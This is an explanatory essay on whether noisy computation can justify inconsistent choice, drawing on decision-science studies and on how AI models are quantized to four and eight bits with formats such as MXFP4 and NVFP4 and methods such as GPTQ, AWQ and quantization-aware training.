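# Quantization and low-precision inference as computational noise imposed by cost

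## Why might noise justify inconsistent choice, and where does precision come in?

Quantization replaces the numbers inside a computer model with the nearest values from a small set, so that each number takes fewer bits. Companies that run large AI models quantize them to save memory, time and money. Such a model has billions of weights, which are numbers set during training that the model multiplies its inputs by. A number's precision is how many bits are used to store it or compute with it. Lowering the precision gives nearly every weight a rounding error, the difference between its original value and its quantized value.

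Some psychologists, neuroscientists and economists argue that a brain with noisy processing can earn more by choosing inconsistently than by following the textbook rules of rational choice, because the resources needed for exactness would outweigh its benefits. Quantization challenges the objection that this argument applies only to biology. According to that objection, artificial agents have no such excuse because computer arithmetic is exact and extra digits cost almost nothing. But the owners of quantized systems pay for every bit and have chosen to buy fewer. How serious this challenge is depends on what the original argument requires.

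### Coherent choice

Decision theorists call choices coherent when they satisfy certain conditions, two of which matter most here. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Independence of irrelevant options requires that the preference between A and B not change when a third option is added or removed.

*Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) gives the standard example of what inconsistent choice costs. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples will trade a pear and one cent for an orange, the orange and a cent for an apple, and the apple and a cent for the original pear. They end up with the same fruit and three cents less, and have no reason to refuse the same trades again. Someone whose ranking of two options depends on a third is similarly vulnerable to whoever chooses which options to offer.

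People do not give the same answer every time, so researchers test a looser condition called weak stochastic transitivity. If a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should pick A over C at least half the time. Random variation around a stable ranking does not break this rule. Someone who values apples slightly above oranges will sometimes pick the orange, but over many trials they will pick the apple more often. A reliable violation therefore points to something more structured than noise added to fixed values.

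### Selective integration

*Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) makes the boldest case that noise can justify inconsistent choice. It studies selective integration, a policy that gives less weight to whichever option is worse on the attribute being considered.

In a choice between a holiday in Bali and one in Berlin, the chooser compares the two on one attribute at a time, say weather, then expense, then culture. The chooser adds the better value to that holiday's running total in full, but multiplies the worse value by 1 − w before adding it to the other holiday's total, where w lies between 0 and 1. After the last attribute, the chooser takes the holiday with the larger total. A w of 1 ignores the worse value on each attribute, while a w of 0 counts both values in full, which is the "lossless" version that standard theory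 recommends.

Noise can get in at two points. Early noise is random error in the inputs to the decision, before the comparison takes place. Late noise is random error added while the inputs are being combined, which in this model means error in the running totals. For option A at step t, the model is

Y_A(t) = (1 − λ) · Y_A(t − 1) + g_A(t) · X_A(t) + ξ · ζ_A(t)

X_A(t) = s_A(t) + σ · ρ_A(t)

Here Y is the running total, s the true attribute value, and X that value with early noise of size σ. The gain g is 1 for the local winner and 1 − w for the local loser. Late noise has size ξ, and ρ and ζ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The leak λ makes the total fade a little at each step, so that recent attributes count for more. (The paper's methods section uses w for the loser's gain itself, so the numbers run the other way there. The notation here follows its main text.)

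For example, three options might have the attribute values A = (3, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 3) and C = (1, 3, 2). Each option's values sum to 6, so a lossless chooser is indifferent among them. Here w is one half, so the losing option's value on each attribute is halved, and there is no noise or leak.

| Comparison | Values after halving the local loser | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A: 3, 2, 0.5; B: 1, 0.5, 3 | A 5.5, B 4.5 |
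| B against C | B: 2, 0.5, 3; C: 0.5, 3, 1 | B 5.5, C 4.5 |
| C against A | C: 0.5, 3, 2; A: 3, 1, 0.5 | C 5.5, A 4.5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each winner scores one point higher on two attributes and two points lower on the third, and the policy penalizes the option that loses on more attributes. The winning margin is 2w, so any w above zero produces the cycle. With noise, each winner is chosen with probability above one half instead of with certainty, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

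The same mechanism breaks independence of irrelevant options. Tsetsos and colleagues give Bali 35 for weather and 15 for expense, and Berlin 10 and 30. With w at 1, Bali wins 35 to 30. They then add Dresden with 5 and 25, which is worse than Berlin on both attributes and so would never be chosen. With three options, the model drops only the lowest value on each attribute. Dresden now has the lowest weather score, so Berlin keeps its 10, but Bali still has the lowest expense score and loses its 15. Berlin now wins 40 to 35.

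### What late noise changes

The better option usually wins more of the attributes, so shrinking the losing value on each one pushes the two running totals further apart and makes late noise less likely to reverse their order. The drawback is that the policy discards information, and sometimes the worse option will win more attributes and be chosen.

Tsetsos and colleagues tested this trade-off by simulation. They drew the correct option's attribute values from a bell curve centred on 100 and the incorrect option's from one centred on 95, both with a standard deviation of 10. For each setting, they simulated a million decisions of twelve steps each. The best w was zero without late noise, which matches the textbook account. With late noise it was above zero, and it rose as the noise grew.

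In a rough calculation from those settings, which treats the final totals as normally distributed, the lossless chooser is right about 89 per cent of the time without late noise, and a selective chooser with w at one half is right about 86 per cent of the time. Adding late noise with a standard deviation of 15 at every step lowers the lossless chooser to about 75 per cent but the selective one only to about 84, because selective weighting widens the average gap between the options from 5 points a step to about 17.

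Early noise has the opposite effect. As it increases, winning an attribute is weaker evidence that an option is better, and the policy ends up amplifying random errors. In the simulations, the best w then moved back toward zero. An agent with noisy inputs but noise-free totals should integrate everything, so noise in itself does not justify inconsistency.

Raising the gain on both inputs is a much simpler way to widen the gap between the totals. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough equal increase "could outperform selective integration by cancelling out late noise". In the same rough calculation, doubling both gains brings the lossless chooser back to about 84 per cent, level with the selective policy, and tripling them brings it to 86, with no intransitivity. Tsetsos and colleagues set the option aside because organisms work within computational and metabolic limits, and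 neurons cannot amplify signals without bound. On their account, selective integration both improves accuracy and saves energy, because shrinking the loser lowers firing rates, whereas amplifying the winner raises them.

That concession is very important because the argument supports inconsistent choice only as a fallback, when the better remedy requires too many resources.

### What people did

The simulations show that the policy can be beneficial. Tsetsos and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people use it.

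In experiment 1, 28 participants watched two streams of nine bars, one pair every 400 milliseconds, and chose the stream with the greater average height. Cyclic trials, built like the example above, were hidden among the ordinary ones. In these, the two streams had equal averages, but one had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. Participants chose that stream at rates of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.62 across the three comparisons in the cycle. The effect was statistically significant in 17 of the 28 participants when each was analyzed individually.

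Two results are evidence against a simpler rule, counting wins and ignoring their sizes, which would also produce this. Participants noticed when the experimenters made every bar in one stream slightly taller, even where that stream lost most of the pairs. They also favoured streams with more variable bars. Selective integration predicts that preference, because a big win counts in full and a big loss only in part. Neither win-counting nor the usual theories in which the brain rescales values to their context predict it.

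The preference for frequent winners doesn't seem to come from haste either. It stayed about the same in experiment 2, where the bars appeared at one pair a second, and grew stronger in experiment 3, where the sequences were longer. If people were only taking shortcuts because they had little time or information, one would expect the preference to shrink.

Experiment 4 was the proper test of transitivity. Each of 21 participants saw one fixed triple of job candidates, rated on intelligence, motivation and experience, and most faced each pairing 162 times. Eleven significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Ten of those cycled in the predicted direction. The other cycled the opposite way, apparently because rare large differences swayed them more than frequent small ones, a pattern the current model does not produce.

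The count drops to three under the stricter triangle test, which allows for the possibility that an apparent cycle comes from switching between transitive rankings. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C a third of the time, B over C over A another third, and C over A over B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, yet over many trials this person picks A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three. Under the triangle test, choices therefore count as intransitive only if P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) exceeds 1, which means that the three rates around the cycle must average more than two thirds. The test would miss a real cycle with rates of about 0.6.

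Tsetsos and colleagues consider the test too conservative for their purpose. They argue that people's preferences about bar heights don't shift with mood. The one obvious source of shifting weights in the task is the tendency to overweight the latest attribute, and when they simulated choosers with that tendency and no selective gating, preferences in cyclic trials were close to chance. This defence is reasonable, but for eight of the eleven violators, the choice rates alone cannot rule out a shifting but transitive ranking, so the case that their preferences are intransitive depends on how well the model fits.

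The link to noise comes from fitting the model to each person's choices. When the model allowed for both early and late noise, estimated late noise averaged about 14 pixels and early noise about 6. The version that fitted best left early noise out. People with more late noise also had a higher w, with correlations of 0.63, 0.80, 0.52 and 0.81 in the four experiments. Because both quantities come from the same fit, the method itself could have produced the link, so the team also fitted artificial data in which the two were unrelated. The correlation there was 0.03. The correlation between late noise and w across participants fits the idea that people tune the policy to their own noise, but the experiments did not test whether raising a person's late noise also raises their w.

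### Finite computational precision

Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to gambles in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, asking why people seem to distort money and probability. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, even though the second pair is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter.

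In the model used by Juechems and colleagues, an agent values a gamble as U = v(x) · w(p), where x is the prize, p is its probability, and v and w are functions that may distort the true numbers (this w is unrelated to the gating parameter). The agent picks gamble 1 over gamble 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(U₁ − U₂)/σ)). Here σ represents late noise, since the agent reads the numbers accurately but errs when multiplying and comparing them. By "finite computational precision" they mean that σ is above zero and cannot be removed. Using fewer bits reduces precision in this sense only if it leads to more of this decision error.

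They then divided prizes and probabilities into ten bins each and used an optimizer to find the values for each bin that earned the most. When σ was zero, the optimizer recovered the true numbers. When σ was above zero, it compressed both functions, making them steep for small quantities and flat for large ones. As with selective integration, the distortion puts some gambles in the wrong order but moves many close calls further from the point where the choice flips. This result holds for roughly bell-shaped error, and uniform error would give a different pattern.

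People usually show another shape for probability, an inverted S that overweights small chances and underweights large ones. To get this shape, Juechems and colleagues had to assume that people also dislike uncertainty about the outcome. When they added a penalty for uncertainty to the agent's objective, the best probability function became an inverted S with its turning point near 0.3, close to the one in the literature.

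To test this, they recruited 200 people online for two experiments of 250 choices each. One group received the prize or nothing, according to the stated odds. The other always received the gamble's expected value, so its members had no risk to avoid. Both groups saw the same kinds of numbers, and an errorless agent would have chosen identically in either. The groups behaved differently, although an account in which all the noise comes from reading the probabilities predicts no difference between them. Simple compression of both money and probability fitted the certain-payment group best, while the inverted S best fitted the other group. In the certain-payment group, people who compressed money more also compressed probability more, as expected if both effects come from the same source of noise.

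The agent in this study values each gamble independently of the rival gamble. It can misjudge gambles, and it can reverse its preference when the odds are rescaled, but over many trials it will satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and ignore irrelevant options. The study therefore shows only that late noise makes distorted values worthwhile. The stronger claim, that late noise makes cyclic preferences worthwhile, depends on selective integration.

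The preprint *Rationally Selected Utility* takes the argument for distortion further. It proposes that a nervous system with limited precision for representing reward selects a utility function to suit the task, either to maximize long-run earnings or to minimize errors, and that nearly every utility function measured in experiments is close to optimal for one of those aims. It also quantifies the benefit of extra cognitive capacity and finds the gains "quite small" as long as the utility function suits the existing capacity. If that is right, an agent may have little reason to increase its precision, even when doing so would take few resources.

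### Four conditions

Pulled apart, the argument for inconsistent choice needs four things to be true of an agent.

1. The noise is late. It has to strike while the agent is combining the evidence, after the inputs have arrived more or less intact.
2. Averaging does not remove it. An agent that can run the same comparison several times, with fresh noise each time, can average the results.
3. Removing it by other means costs more than it is worth.
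4. The policy took shape under it, through evolution, learning or deliberate design.

Even for people, the timing of the noise is in dispute. In his lectures *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, Woodford (2022) argues that late noise alone cannot explain some things that early noise can. Suppose people choose between a sure sum and a chance at a larger one. If they compute the values accurately and only the final comparison is noisy, multiplying both sums by ten should make their choices more predictable. In experiments by Khaw and colleagues that Woodford presents, choices depended on the ratio of the sums, as one would expect if people hold each amount in an imprecise, roughly logarithmic form. Woodford allows that the comparison may be noisy as well. He also separates early from late noise differently than Tsetsos and colleagues do. If someone reads a number correctly but retrieves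 it imprecisely when combining it with others, he counts that as early noise. Whether an error counts as early or late can thus depend on how the process is described, which will matter for machines too.

In the rough calculation above, averaging four runs over the same inputs, each with its own late noise, helps as much as doubling both gains. With enough runs, the lossless chooser climbs back toward 89 per cent and the best w returns to zero. A person can reconsider a decision, but Tsetsos and colleagues treat some neural noise as irreducible even in people who are paying close attention. Averaging also reduces only errors that vary between runs, not errors that repeat exactly.

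Glimcher argues that more precise neural computation uses more energy, and that past some point, reducing intransitivity further might use more energy than it brings in. *Rational Imprecision* formalizes this tradeoff with a decision maker who weighs the cost of reducing mistakes against the value of choosing correctly. The cost is measured by the reduction in Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. In both accounts, the agent adds precision only as long as the benefit justifies the cost. Even a modest cost can therefore justify some imprecision if the next unit of precision adds as little value as *Rationally Selected Utility* claims.

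Inconsistency counts as a sensible policy only when something has adjusted the policy to the noise, and this requirement about the policy's history is the easiest to forget. Adding late noise to the lossless chooser, with nothing else changed, lowers its accuracy from 89 per cent to 75 and makes its answers less repeatable, with no benefit. It does not make the chooser selectively inconsistent either, because random errors around equal gains do not create a systematic cycle. For people, the correlations between late noise and w are evidence of such adjustment, and so is the way Juechems and colleagues' participants changed with the payment scheme.

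### The premise that digital precision is cheap

Tsetsos and colleagues rule out higher gains on metabolic grounds. Computers have no metabolism, and they can easily multiply two numbers by ten before adding them. A digital agent therefore seems able to keep late noise negligible with very little extra computation, in which case the argument for inconsistency would not apply to it.

The parts of this reply are easier to find than a source that makes it in full. The classic statement of the part about how easily precision can be added is *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that reducing the noise level is "increasingly difficult in an analogy mechanism, and increasingly easy in a ...". Analog machines represent numbers by physical quantities such as currents, while digital machines represent them by digits. In an analog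 machine of his day, a precision of one part in a thousand was easy, one in a hundred thousand very difficult, and one in a million impossible. A digital machine gets the same improvements by adding decimal places, and each added place enlarges the machine by a smaller proportion. Going from three places to four enlarges it by 33 per cent, and going from ten to eleven by only 10.

He was comparing ways to build a computer and did not discuss choices between apples and pears. A closer source for the part of the reply about minds is *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), which attributes the distinctive features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. Machines, according to the article, can copy what one system has learned directly into another and can train a single system on experience gathered in parallel. On this view, human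 minds solve a particular subset of the problems that an artificial system might face. One could easily conclude that machines should not have habits that arise from human limits, but the article does not draw that conclusion about inconsistent choice.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) relates its work to "computational rationality", the idea that an AI system decides well when it finds the option with the greatest utility, taking into account the resources that computing requires. Under that definition, the resources used for precision count when judging a computer's decisions, just as they do for a brain's.

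Von Neumann's figures make a stronger case for using fewer digits than his conclusion suggests. His percentages measure the size of the machine, and they fall because each added digit takes up the same space in a larger machine. He also estimated that multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about ten times ten elementary steps. By that count, an eleventh digit adds 21 per cent to the work, and halving the digits cuts it by three quarters. The savings were hardly worth a loss of accuracy for a machine with a few thousand parts and a million multiplications to do, but companies that serve models with billions of weights to millions of users do cut their numbers from sixteen bits to eight or four.

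Quantization raises that challenge because people who could pay for more precision decide that it costs too much, which resembles the trade that Glimcher attributes to evolution. Digital systems may therefore meet the condition about cost, but they don't automatically meet the other conditions. Von Neumann had already seen one difficulty. He said that rounding off a product puts a digital machine in qualitatively the same situation as an analog one, since the result is the product plus a small extra term. But arithmetic completely determines that term in a digital machine, and it can be treated as random, to a good approximation, only because it varies so irregularly from case to case. He was thinking of machines that kept ten decimal digits, whereas a four-bit number can take only sixteen values.

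## How does quantization work?

Most of a large language model's computation is multiplication and addition. At each layer, the model multiplies a list of activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input, by weights and adds up the products. The weights stay the same for every input.

Quantization can apply to both, and also to a third set of numbers, the key-value cache. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token draws on the earlier ones through their keys and values, lists of numbers that the model stores so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, this cache grows with both the length of the text and the number of requests a machine handles at once, and can take up more memory than the weights.

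Weights need rounding only once, before anyone uses the model. Activations and cache entries don't exist until a user sends input, so the system has to round them as it runs. Engineers write W4A16 for a model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4A4 for one that uses 4 bits for both. W4A16 saves memory, but the chip expands each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the multiplication still happens at 16 bits. W4A4 also reduces the computation needed for multiplication, but both numbers being multiplied then carry rounding errors.

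### Sixteen, eight and four bits

Most formats in use are floating-point, the binary version of scientific notation. One bit sets the sign, the exponent bits set a power of two, and the mantissa bits set a point between that power and the next. More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more mantissa bits reduce the spacing between its values.

BF16, a common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Smaller floats are named for these two counts. *MX+* (2025) lists two 8-bit floats, E4M3 and E5M2, alongside INT8, an 8-bit integer format with evenly spaced values. The standard 4-bit float is E2M1. Between 1 and 2, BF16 values are 1/128 apart and E4M3 values are 1/8 apart, while E2M1 can represent only 1.5.

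E2M1 has eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Its sixteen codes represent fifteen different numbers, because plus zero and minus zero are equal. The gaps between magnitudes are 0.5 up to 2, 1 from 2 to 4, and 2 from 4 to 6. In *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the format to a tiny ruler with a handful of marks, which is useful only if something else fits the ruler to the numbers. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) notes that the largest magnitude is 12 times the smallest nonzero one. Any weight with a magnitude below 0.25 would round to zero.

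### Scale factors

A scale factor stretches or shrinks the ruler to suit a group of numbers. For each number x in the group,

q = round(x / s)

x̂ = s · q

Here s is the scale factor, "round" picks the nearest value that the format allows, and x̂ is the restored number. The system keeps q and s and discards x. Usually, s is the largest magnitude in the group divided by the largest value in the format, which is 6 for E2M1. This maps the number with the largest magnitude exactly to the end of the format's range.

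This example assumes that the system can store the scale factor s exactly. In a group of four weights, 0.11, 0.24, −0.37 and 0.60, the largest is 0.60, so s is 0.1. Replacing 0.60 with 2.4 raises s to 0.4. Each cell below gives the weight after division, after rounding and after multiplying back.

| Original weight | Largest is 0.60, s = 0.1 | Largest is 2.4, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.1 → 1 → 0.1 | 0.275 → 0.5 → 0.2 |
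| 0.24 | 2.4 → 2 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.5 → 0.2 |
| −0.37 | −3.7 → −4 → −0.4 | −0.925 → −1 → −0.4 |
| 0.60 or 2.4 | 6 → 6 → 0.6 | 6 → 6 → 2.4 |

In the first group, the four weights stay distinct. In the second, 0.11 and 0.24 start with the same values as before, but both become 0.2 because the group also contains a large weight.

This matters when the model relies on that difference. Suppose the activations are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the layer subtracts the second weight from the first. The result is −0.13 before quantization. After quantization, it is −0.1 with the first group and 0 with the second.

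Values often have much larger neighbours. Jokar describes activations in language models as mostly moderate, with a few many times larger than the rest, and weights as less extreme but still uneven. Clipping these outliers loses information that the model needs. Deleting the outlier features harms a model far more than deleting the same number of features at random. Some systems store the outliers separately at 16 bits, but this breaks up the uniform grid of small numbers that makes low-precision multiplication fast.

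### Block scaling

An outlier reduces precision only for the numbers that share its scale factor, so block scaling limits the damage by giving each small block of numbers its own scale factor. *MXCode* (2026) calculates the storage per value as the bits used for the value itself plus the scale factor's bits divided by the block size. Giving every number its own 16-bit scale factor would add 16 bits per number, which would defeat the purpose of quantization.

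The two main 4-bit formats both use E2M1 for individual values, but their blocks differ. MXFP4 belongs to the microscaling family, an open standard that *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) describes. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values an 8-bit scale factor, so it uses an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value. The family's 8-bit formats use 8.25 bits per value by the same calculation.

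MXFP4's scale factor must be a power of two. *Cruella* (2026), which describes a chip design for these formats, explains that this lets the chip apply the factor by adding to an exponent or shifting digits instead of multiplying. The chip can also multiply and add up the values in a block before applying the scale.

A power of two rarely puts the largest value on the top mark, however. According to Jokar, the standard sets the scale factor at

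s = 2^(⌊log₂ M⌋ − 2)

where M is the largest magnitude in the block and the half-brackets mean rounding down. After division, M lands somewhere between 4 and 8, although the marks stop at 6. If it lands near 4, the top of the ruler goes unused, and if it lands above 6, the format has to cut it back. For example, a block whose largest value is 0.9 gets a scale factor of 0.125. Dividing gives 7.2, which the format can store only as 6, so 0.9 comes back as 0.75.

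One remedy, described in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), is to round the scale factor up instead of down. In the same example, the scale factor becomes 0.25, and 0.9 comes back as 1.0. The value is no longer clipped, but every small value in the block is now rounded more coarsely because the steps between representable values are wider.

NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 values and stores each block's scale factor in E4M3, an 8-bit format that can represent values between powers of two. This takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per value. E4M3 covers a narrower range than MXFP4's scale factors, so NVFP4 adds one 32-bit scale factor for each tensor (a whole array of weights or activations) to bring the block scales into range. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes power-of-two scale factors as simpler and possibly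 good enough for weights and activations that are less sensitive to the scale.

Each format gives a different result for the second worked group. In these calculations, the rest of the block holds only smaller values, and NVFP4's tensor-wide factor is 1.

| Original weight | Exact scale, 0.4 | MXFP4 scale, 0.5 | NVFP4 scale, 0.40625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.203 |
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.203 |
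| −0.37 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.406 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.438 |

MXFP4 rounds the smallest weight to zero, gives the next two the same magnitude, and reduces the largest by a sixth. NVFP4 uses a scale factor close to the exact one, but still rounds 0.11 and 0.24 to the same magnitude. A finer scale factor mainly improves the accuracy of the largest value, while reducing the number of values an outlier affects requires smaller blocks.

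Jokar reports an NVIDIA training experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model in which MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens of text to match the loss, or prediction error, that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion. The experiment changed the block size and the type of scale factor together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

Within a multiplication, only the inputs are rounded to four bits. NVIDIA's chips multiply the 4-bit values in a block, apply the scale factors and add the results into a 32-bit total. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that the output is no longer in MXFP4, and that converting it back is a separate step, needed only if the next operation also uses the format.

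### Rounding a finished model

Post-training quantization rounds the values in a finished model without training it further at low precision. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value, which minimizes the error in that weight. But the model's outputs depend on sums of many weights times activations, and the errors in those sums can cancel or add up.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, therefore minimize the error in each layer's output. They run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and record the inputs X that reach a layer with weights W. They then look for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize

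‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the total squared difference between the layer's original outputs and its new ones. The method rounds the weights in turn, and after each one it adjusts the weights still waiting to make up for the error. If it has just rounded weight w_q, it changes the remaining weights by

δ = −(w_q − round(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

where H = 2XXᵀ records how strongly the inputs vary together.

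In a simple case, two weights both equal 0.24, their inputs are nearly always equal to each other, and the allowed values are 0.1 apart. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value gives 0.2, so the pair contributes 0.4 times the input instead of 0.48. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.2 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3. The pair now contributes 0.5 times the input. The second weight is further from its original value, but the error in the output has fallen from 0.08 to 0.02 times the input.

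An earlier version of this procedure quantized weights one at a time, always choosing the one that would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that any fixed order works almost as well on large layers. All the rows of a weight matrix can then use the same order and share most of the calculation, which let the team quantize a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

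*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) also measures the error in a layer's output, but it rescales the weights before rounding them. The method relies on the finding that a few weights matter far more than the rest. The paper tests this by rounding OPT-6.7B, an older model with 6.7 billion weights, to 3 bits and measuring its perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

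| Treatment of OPT-6.7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original 16-bit model | 10.86 |
| All weights rounded to 3 bits | 23.54 |
| Kept at 16 bits: 1% of channels, chosen at random | 24.23 |
| Kept at 16 bits: 1% with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| Kept at 16 bits: 1% with the largest activations | 11.39 |

A channel here is the set of weights that multiply the same activation. Protecting the channels with the largest weights hardly helped, but protecting those with the largest activations repaired nearly all the damage. This makes sense because the layer multiplies each weight's rounding error by its channel's activation.

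Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights is hard to do efficiently in hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor such as 2 and dividing the matching activations by the same factor. The product stays the same, but halving the activation also halves the effect of the weight's rounding error, as long as the larger weight doesn't raise the scale factor of its group.

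In the second worked group, doubling 0.11 gives 0.22. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.55, which rounds to 0.5, and multiplying by 0.4 again gives 0.2. Because the activation is halved, the weight now acts like 0.1. Its neighbour 0.24 still becomes 0.2, so the two weights differ again, as they did before the outlier made them round to the same value.

For OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in the important channels brought perplexity down to 11.92. Multiplying them by 4 gave 12.36, because the enlarged weights raised the scale factor of about a fifth of the groups, and the other weights in those groups were rounded more coarsely. The full AWQ method searches for factors that minimize the change in the layer's output. It reached 11.39, as good as keeping 1 per cent of the channels at 16 bits. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its calibration text too closely and distort the model elsewhere. AWQ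 uses only the average size of each activation from that text to set its candidate factors, so it is less prone to overfitting.

A third approach, rotation, deals with the outliers themselves. Rotating a layer's activations and weights in the same way spreads the large values across the list but leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the two rotations cancel in the multiplication. The aim is to lower the ratio of a group's largest magnitude to its typical magnitude (the root mean square), since a shared scale factor works best when that ratio is small.

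A standard rotation for four numbers adds and subtracts them in four different patterns and halves the results. It turns 0.11, 0.24, −0.37 and 2.4 into 1.19, −1.45, −0.84 and 1.32. The ratio of the largest magnitude to the root mean square falls from 1.97, close to the maximum of 2 for four numbers, to 1.19. The rotation cuts the total squared rounding error by about 60 per cent with evenly spaced 4-bit integers. But with E2M1 and an exact scale, the error becomes more than seven times larger, because three of the four rotated numbers fall where the format's representable values are furthest apart.

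An example with four numbers is weak evidence, but measurements on real models give the contrast some support. Jokar measured rounding error on activations from a small language model and found that rotation cut the squared error to about a quarter with 4-bit integers, but only to about half with E2M1. The survey also cites work on an 8-billion-parameter model in which rotation reduced the error for 8-bit integers and increased it for 8-bit floats.

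QuaRot uses a fixed rotation, while SpinQuant learns one. With MXFP4, rotating within each block usually helps, but in a comparison that Jokar reports, QuaRot's fixed rotation across the whole layer scored 6.4 points below plain rounding. The survey leaves the cause of that gap as an open problem.

### Training with the rounding in place

GPTQ, AWQ and rotation are designed to preserve what the original model computed, while quantization-aware training lets the model change. The developer rounds the weights during training, measures the training loss of the whole rounded model, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

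Training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but rounding hides small nudges. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.24 rounds to 0.2. Moving it to 0.241 leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated slope is zero and the weight never moves. The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating rounding, only when calculating the slope, as if it left the number unchanged. The developer keeps a precise master copy of each weight, where the nudges accumulate. Once the master copy passes 0.25, the rounded weight jumps to 0.3.

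*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this procedure in the V4 models, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built as mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek introduced 4-bit rounding during post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

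The optimizer, the program that updates the weights, holds the master copies at 32 bits. At each training step, the system does the following with the expert weights:

1. It rounds the master weights to MXFP4. This is where information is lost.
2. It converts the MXFP4 weights to 8-bit E4M3 numbers and runs the model with those.
3. It calculates the slopes with respect to the 8-bit weights and applies them directly to the 32-bit masters, as the straight-through estimator prescribes.

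DeepSeek calls the second step lossless. The 8-bit format uses one scale factor for each square of 128 by 128 weights, which contains 512 MXFP4 blocks, each with its own scale factor. The extra exponent bits in E4M3 can represent the differences between those factors. For example, if one block has a scale factor of 1 and another has 1/8, a stored value of 3 in the second block stands for 0.375, which E4M3 represents exactly. This works only if the largest and smallest factors in a square are not too far apart, and DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition. The conversion lets the company reuse its existing 8-bit training software, but it doesn't recover anything lost in the first step.

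In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates many sample answers, called rollouts. A scoring system grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating rollouts doesn't require slopes, so DeepSeek uses actual 4-bit weights for them, as it does when serving users. The rewarded answers therefore come from the same rounded model that the public will use, rather than from a slightly different 16-bit version.

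This history matters because noise can justify a policy only if the policy took shape under that noise. A model rounded only after training had no chance to adapt to the rounding, whereas DeepSeek-V4's weights adjusted to it while training was shaping the model's behaviour.

DeepSeek applied 4-bit rounding to one set of activations as well. The model has an indexer that scores earlier parts of a long text and picks the ones worth consulting, and its comparisons now run entirely in FP4. DeepSeek also cut the resulting scores from 32 bits to 16. That doubled the speed of the selection step, which still picked 99.7 per cent of the same cache entries. According to Jokar, DeepSeek's published code rotates these activations before rounding them, so rotation and quantization-aware training can work together. (Huang and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V4 uses NVFP4's blocks of 16, but DeepSeek's own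 report specifies MXFP4 and blocks of 32.)

### What stays at higher precision

A "4-bit model" usually stores many of its numbers in more than four bits. Jokar compared the published details of several releases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its expert weights in MXFP4, but does not use that format for the attention layers, the router that assigns tokens to experts, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, or the output layer that turns numbers back into tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 4-bit integers for most of its experts and 16 bits for those four parts. DeepSeek-V4 keeps most of its weights outside the experts at 8 bits.

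The experts are the obvious part to quantize. They hold over 90 per cent of the parameters in the gpt-oss models, according to Huang and colleagues, and Jokar describes them as having few outliers. Rounding the other parts would save little memory because they are small, and some are sensitive to error. A router, for example, either selects an expert or doesn't, so a small error can send a token to a different expert.

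NVIDIA tested sensitivity more directly while training a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4. Training broke down when every linear layer (the kind that multiplies activations by weights) used four bits, because the last few layers needed a wider range and finer steps than the format provides. NVIDIA kept the first two blocks of layers and the last eight at 16 bits, about 16 per cent of the linear layers, though training was also stable in a later test with only the last four blocks at 16 bits. The master weights and accumulated gradients stayed at 32 bits.

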